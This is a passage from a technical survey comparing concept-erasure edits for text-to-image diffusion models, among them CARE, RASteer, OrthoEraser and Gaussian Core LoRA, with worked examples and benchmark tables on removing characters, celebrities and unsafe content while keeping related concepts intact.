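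Zhang and colleagues' alternative forbids changes along directions that the kept concepts use. If P is the projection onto the remaining directions, the edit for one target is

W′ = W + W(a − t)(Pt)ᵀ / (tᵀPt)

This is still a rank-one edit, with the same formula as AlphaEdit but without the stabilising constant. It maps the target exactly to its anchor and leaves the listed concepts unchanged, but only if part of t lies outside the directions they span. In the example, Pt is zero, so the edit doesn't exist. A developer can get around this by protecting only the strongest directions of the kept concepts. If most of them are cartoon characters, the strongest direction is roughly the first coordinate. With only that direction protected, the edit applies the full change to Snoopy and none to Mickey, but it also applies the full change to the real dog. The method therefore works well only if the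 kept concepts lie almost entirely within the protected directions.

Zhang and colleagues found that this method preserved other concepts better than earlier ones did. In one test, they compared it with UCE at about the same level of removal. UCE's official code edits only the last token of the target's name, so "golf ball" became something like "golf sphere", and a classifier still recognised golf balls in 12% of the images. Applying UCE to every token reduced this to 2%, close to their own method's result. Accuracy on the other objects fell by 16.2 percentage points with the corrected UCE but by only 3.3 points with their method. Both methods make linear changes computed by a formula, so most of UCE's damage here came from the choice of edit, not from linearity.

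Even their method doesn't perfectly preserve the concepts it is meant to keep. It protects the vector for "church" when the word appears by itself, but the vector in a real prompt is slightly different because the text encoder also mixes in the word's position and the surrounding words.

*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that the form of these edits is to blame. It claims that adding a correction to W changes both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them, which inevitably damages other concepts. The paper's method, OCE, replaces W with QW, where Q is a rotation or reflection, which preserves both. In a small experiment with the prompt "cat", halving all the weights hardly changed the image, rotating all the columns together changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the picture.

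But QW = W + (Q − I)W, so a rotation is itself an additive correction, and the additive methods could already make every edit that OCE can. If OCE does less damage, as its tests indicate, the additive methods must have used worse corrections than they could have. Using only rotations also limits what OCE can remove. A rotation preserves the angle between the outputs for "Snoopy" and "dog", so it can't turn the first into the second while leaving the output for "dog" unchanged, as an unrestricted linear edit can.

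### Removing only what sets the target apart

Several newer methods leave the matrices alone and edit the vectors that cross-attention produces. One of them, AdaVD, works on the values. Let t now be the value recorded for the target concept, and v the value for a token in the current prompt. AdaVD computes

v → v − δ · t(tᵀv) / (tᵀt)

This is a projection edit multiplied by a soft gate δ, which is small when v and t point in different directions and grows as they align. Upman, Jain and Gowda (2026), in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage*, argue that t contains more than the target. Snoopy's value includes features that cartoon characters share, and deleting the whole direction removes those as well. Their method, CARE, records the values of a few concepts to keep, usually six, as the rows of a matrix B. It then replaces t in the subtraction with

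d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹t

where M is the number of kept concepts and γ is a positive constant. The inverse shrinks the parts of t that lie in directions where the kept concepts have large values.

Suppose the first coordinate of a value represents general cartoon features and the second represents features unique to Snoopy. Snoopy's value is (1, 1) and Mickey's is (2, 0). The kept concepts have a mean square of 4 on the first coordinate and 0 on the second, and γ is 0.5, so CARE's direction d is proportional to (1, 9). With the gate fully open, AdaVD changes Mickey's value from (2, 0) to (1, −1), while CARE changes it only to (1.98, −0.22). AdaVD reduces Snoopy's value to (0, 0). CARE changes it to (0.88, −0.10), which keeps most of the general cartoon features but almost nothing specific to Snoopy.

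As γ grows, CARE turns into AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, d approaches the part of t that is perpendicular to all the kept values. Upman and colleagues prove that deleting this part doesn't change any value that is a weighted sum of the kept ones. If the target's value is also such a sum, this part is zero and there is nothing to delete.

CARE was tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. The CLIP score uses a separate model to measure how well an image matches its prompt, so a low score for "Snoopy" indicates removal. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares images from the edited and original models and is zero when the two sets have the same statistics. It depends on the number of images and other settings, so its values are comparable only within a study. MACE, in the table, is an older method that combines closed-form edits with LoRA patches. The figures for MACE and AdaVD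 come from the AdaVD paper's evaluation.

| Edit to remove Snoopy | Snoopy, CLIP score | Mickey, FID | SpongeBob, FID | Pikachu, FID | Dog, FID | Legislator, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 20.8 | 118.0 | 111.9 | 82.0 | 43.3 | 66.0 |
| AdaVD | 20.3 | 5.7 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 | 6.1 |
| CARE | 19.4 | 4.4 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 |

The three edits removed Snoopy to a similar extent, but MACE did far more damage than the other two. It most damaged the other cartoon characters, as we would expect if they share features with Snoopy. MACE's trained patches have more free parameters than AdaVD's single direction, so a lack of flexibility doesn't explain the difference. AdaVD's form does give it one advantage, because its gate can nearly switch off the edit for other prompts.

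CARE's improvement over AdaVD is smaller but easier to interpret, because both methods use the same gate and delete one direction from each value, differing only in which direction they choose. The improvement also appears for faces. With Bruce Lee as the target, CARE lowered the target's CLIP score from AdaVD's 20.7 to 18.4 and Tom Cruise's FID from 13.1 to 5.9. But with Melania Trump as the target, Anne Hathaway's FID rose slightly, from 6.5 to 6.9. And when Upman and colleagues removed Snoopy and Mickey together, CARE removed Mickey less completely than AdaVD did (22.6 against 19.9).

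In the full results, CARE's removal of Snoopy also lowered the CLIP scores of concepts it was meant to keep. SpongeBob's score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, about half as large a drop as Snoopy's own, and Mickey's fell from 26.5 to 23.9. AdaVD left both scores almost unchanged. Upman and colleagues treat the CLIP scores of kept concepts as secondary, but a lower score means that the images match their prompts less well, which is collateral damage. SpongeBob's 22.7 may be an error, however. Images that matched the prompt so much less would probably not have kept such a low FID, and SpongeBob's score was 27.2 when CARE removed both Snoopy and Mickey.

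The protection can also be too strong. For Bruce Lee, the CLIP score stayed at about 30 with γ up to 0.1, so the edit removed almost nothing. At 0.2 the score dropped to 17.2. Removal was also weaker (a score of 22.9), and Tom Cruise's images were damaged more, when the kept concepts were closely related to Bruce Lee than when they were chosen to be separate from him. Upman and colleagues say removal was weaker because the protected directions absorbed part of what identifies the target.

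### The same correction on other parts of the model

RASteer applies a similar correction to the output of each cross-attention layer, at every patch of the image. The method it builds on, CASteer, computes a unit vector f from the difference between average activations with and without the target concept. It then edits each activation h as follows:

h → h − β · max(fᵀh, 0) · f

The edit changes an activation only if it has a positive component along f, but many activations for kept concepts also have one. When Wu and colleagues tried to remove Sonic, a gate at the default threshold fired on 65% of the activations for Snoopy, a kept concept, and missed 21% of those for Sonic.

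RASteer computes a direction for each kept concept in the same way and subtracts part of what f shares with those directions. If o is the share of f's squared length that lies in the span of the kept directions, RASteer removes a fraction 1 − o of the shared part and rescales the result to length one. It removes 90% of the shared part when the overlap o is 0.1, but only 20% when o is 0.8. It leaves some of the shared part in place because removing all of it can turn the edit away from its target. At an overlap of 0.5, full removal leaves a direction 45 degrees from the original, while RASteer leaves one 18 degrees away.

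When Wu and colleagues removed Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a classifier still recognised Snoopy in 25.4% of images with the uncorrected direction and in 10.8% with RASteer's correction. The correction also lowered the FID for Mickey from 171 to 82. Because it improved both removal and preservation, the uncorrected direction was a poor choice among edits of this form. RASteer also did better on both measures than UCE, which left Snoopy recognisable in 82.9% of images with an FID of 93 for Mickey, and MACE, which left Snoopy recognisable in 62.9% with an FID of 130.

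Removing the whole shared part gave a lower FID for the kept concepts, but the images stayed closer to the target concept. For Van Gogh's style, the measures of removal conflicted. Full removal cut the classifier's recognition rate from 32.9% to 11.2% but raised the images' CLIP score against Van Gogh prompts. A style has no sharp boundary, so how well an edit has removed it depends partly on the test.

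Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, apply the idea to the features of a sparse autoencoder. They first find the features that respond most strongly to prompts about nudity. They then switch these off, run the autoencoder again on the altered activation, and note which harmless features change most. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions of those harmless features, the edit is

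h → h − λ(I − QQᵀ)s

where s is the sum of the nudity features' contributions to h. The edit leaves the part of h in the protected directions exactly as it was. Its direction can vary with the prompt, because s depends on which nudity features are active.

On a standard set of prompts, a detector found 646 exposed body parts in images from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, compared with 5 with OrthoEraser and 17 with the next best method. On everyday COCO captions, OrthoEraser's FID was 1.15, compared with 16.64 for the next best method. Such captions rarely activate the nudity features, and the edit does nothing when all of those features are inactive. The low FID therefore shows that the edit leaves unrelated images alone, but it is little evidence of how the edit affects closely related images, such as those of people in swimwear.

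Wu and colleagues ran the same kind of test as the *OrthoEraser* study, with the same model and detector, but got very different results for some older methods. After applying SPM, which trains a small adapter for each concept, they found 608 exposed body parts, compared with 612 before, whereas the *OrthoEraser* study reports 56. They explain that SPM responds to words in the prompt, and that these prompts often imply nudity without naming it. For UCE, the COCO FID was 72.0 in one study and 22.9 in the other. Whatever the cause, the setup of a baseline can matter more than the differences between the best methods, so comparisons between versions of one method are more reliable than rankings across papers.

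CARE, RASteer and OrthoEraser all keep the mathematical form of the edit simple and use information about kept concepts to find a better direction. RASteer's results also show that making an edit stronger is no substitute for finding a better direction. Raising the strength β from 2 to 3 reduced the number of exposed body parts from 13 to 4, but at β = 4 the number rose to 16 and the images for COCO captions differed more from the originals.

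### Broad concepts and updates that vary with the prompt

Removing a general concept may not remove all its particular cases. "Violence" covers street fights, battlefields and injuries, whereas Snoopy looks much the same in every picture. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that a model edited to remove "car" could still draw a red car. It also shows that removing several subconcepts one after another erased the general concept more effectively than removing them all at once or removing only the general concept.

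MACE handles many targets by training a separate LoRA patch for each and merging the patches into one update, which is the same for every prompt. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that one fixed update suits a broad concept poorly, because it averages the changes that different kinds of prompt need. A weak update fails to remove the concept for some kinds of prompt, while a strong one damages harmless images of similar things.

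Their patch has the form

ΔW = g(z) · B · C(z) · A

where z is a short summary of the prompt's text vectors. An ordinary LoRA patch is BA, so the new parts are the gate g(z) and the small matrix C(z), called the core. Before training, the method groups prompts about the target concept into clusters using a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It chose three clusters for hate and five for violence. For a new prompt, the gate is near zero if z is far from every cluster. Otherwise, a small trained network computes the core from the probabilities that the prompt belongs to each cluster. A and B stay the same for all prompts, so the core can only recombine directions that they already contain.

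Gong and colleagues support their argument with a simple theorem. If each prompt has its own best core, and the loss grows with the squared distance from it, the best fixed core is the average of the prompts' best cores, and the remaining loss is their variance. For instance, if half the prompts need a core of 1 and the other half need 3, the best fixed core is 2, which is off by 1 for every prompt.

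The theorem assumes that each prompt has a single best core, which may be false. A fixed patch can change different inputs differently, because its effect on an input u is BAu. If street fights and battlefields correspond to different input directions, one fixed patch with enough rank can make the right change to each. By the span condition, a fixed linear patch has difficulty when the required changes conflict, and a broad concept doesn't always require conflicting changes.

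The clusters do seem relevant to training. For violence, the patch's gradients for two prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.21 if the prompts were in the same cluster and 0.06 if they were in different ones. Even within a cluster, though, the gradients mostly pointed in different directions.

The main test applied a separate edit to Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of seven kinds of unsafe content. An automatic classifier labeled images as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe images given below is the average over the seven kinds. FID and CLIP scores are for images generated from everyday COCO captions. The prototype-based method was the strongest competitor.

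| Method | Unsafe images | COCO FID | COCO CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 33.1% | – | 28.6 |
| AdaVD | 9.9% | 43.8 | 23.3 |
| MACE | 6.1% | 38.5 | 23.8 |
| Prototype-based method | 5.0% | 26.5 | 25.7 |
| Gaussian Core LoRA | 4.6% | 22.6 | 27.4 |

Gaussian Core LoRA removed more unsafe content than MACE and did less damage, so we can rank it above MACE even though the two removed different amounts. AdaVD barely changed other concepts when the target was Snoopy, but when the target was unsafe content, it had the worst preservation scores of all the edits tested and removed less than all but one of them. The two AdaVD results come from different studies, but they are what we would expect if a single recorded direction suits a narrow concept much better than a broad one.

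The comparison with MACE can't isolate the effect of the varying core, because the methods also differ in their training. A closer test replaces the full method with a standard LoRA patch:

| Version of the patch | Unsafe images, sexual content | Unsafe images, violence |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 4.8% | 15.3% |
| Core chosen by the single most likely cluster | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Core that only rescales each direction | 1.3% | 7.3% |
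| Full method | 0.0% | 5.5% |

An update that varies with the prompt therefore removed more. But Gong and colleagues report only removal in this test, so the test doesn't show whether the standard patch would do more damage if it removed as much.

In other experiments on violence, a more flexible edit removed more unsafe images up to a point, but each increase in flexibility also changed everyday images more. Raising the rank of the core's prompt-dependent part from 2 to 6 reduced unsafe images from 8.3% to 5.5%, but increased the COCO FID from 20.9 to 23.2. Using seven clusters instead of five increased the FID to 25.1 and didn't improve removal.

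### Suppressing one class in an image classifier

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) compares three forms of edit on a simpler problem, removing a class from an image classifier. The classifier sorts photographs into ten classes, including churches, golf balls and petrol pumps. Flovik's method finds a sparse autoencoder feature typical of the target class, then shrinks each final-layer weight in proportion to how much the feature contributes to that weight's input. The other two edits are a ROME-style rank-one change and a constant steering vector.

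All three reduced accuracy on the target class to almost zero with little effect on the others. This doesn't mean the three forms are equally capable, because the task doesn't require an edit to distinguish between inputs, so even the simplest form is sufficient. The classifier computes one score per class and picks the highest, so subtracting a large constant from the "church" score stops it from ever choosing that class and leaves the other nine scores unchanged. Adding a constant vector just before the final layer changes each class's score by a constant, so a well-chosen vector comes close to this ideal edit.

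Flovik found more side effects on a dataset with 100 classes, where classes shared more features. Side effects also appeared among the original ten classes when the edit targeted a feature instead of a whole class. For example, churches and some old petrol pumps both activated a "tower" feature. Suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps, slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, and hardly affected churches, which have other recognisable features such as stained glass. As with steering in language models, knowing that two classes share a feature isn't enough to predict which of them an edit will harm.

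### Related concepts in images and in language

The results from image generators agree with those from language models in several ways. The choice of direction often matters more than the form of the edit. CARE and RASteer improved on earlier edits of the same form, and in language models Steer2Edit did so by selecting components carefully and *CrispEdit* by its choice of directions. An edit can also fail if it protects kept inputs too strictly. CARE with a small γ failed to remove Bruce Lee, and AlphaEdit barely changed refusals when it had to protect harmless prompts. Letting the edit depend on the input seems to help most when the target varies, although the image studies provide less controlled evidence for this than the language-model tests that put a gate in front of a steering vector.

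In both fields, general benchmarks also miss damage to concepts closely related to the removed one. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* argues that the usual metrics for concept erasure fail to detect this damage. For example, an edit to remove "red car" also changed the model's images of a red bus. The paper argues that these metrics also miss the leakage of attributes to objects that shouldn't have them.

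Related concepts are much easier to define for images, at least when the target is an object, a character or a style. A researcher can start from "red car" and change one attribute at a time to produce neighbours such as "red bus" and "blue car". Cartoon characters, painters and celebrities form natural groups, so after an edit that removes Snoopy, a classifier can check whether pictures of Mickey are still recognisable. The edit also has a clear goal, since any recognisable picture of Snoopy counts as a failure.

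A nurse and a poisoner who ask about a drug's toxic dose differ in their purpose, which may not be clear from the text. No classifier detects purpose as reliably as classifiers detect cartoon characters.

Images raise the same difficulty when the target is a category of harm. Anatomical drawings, classical sculptures and photographs of breastfeeding are all close to nudity, and developers may disagree about which to keep. Wu and colleagues protected six concepts when they removed nudity: person, dog, car, pizza, train and bench. Only "person" is close to nudity, so good results on these six wouldn't show whether the model can still produce anatomical drawings for a medical textbook.
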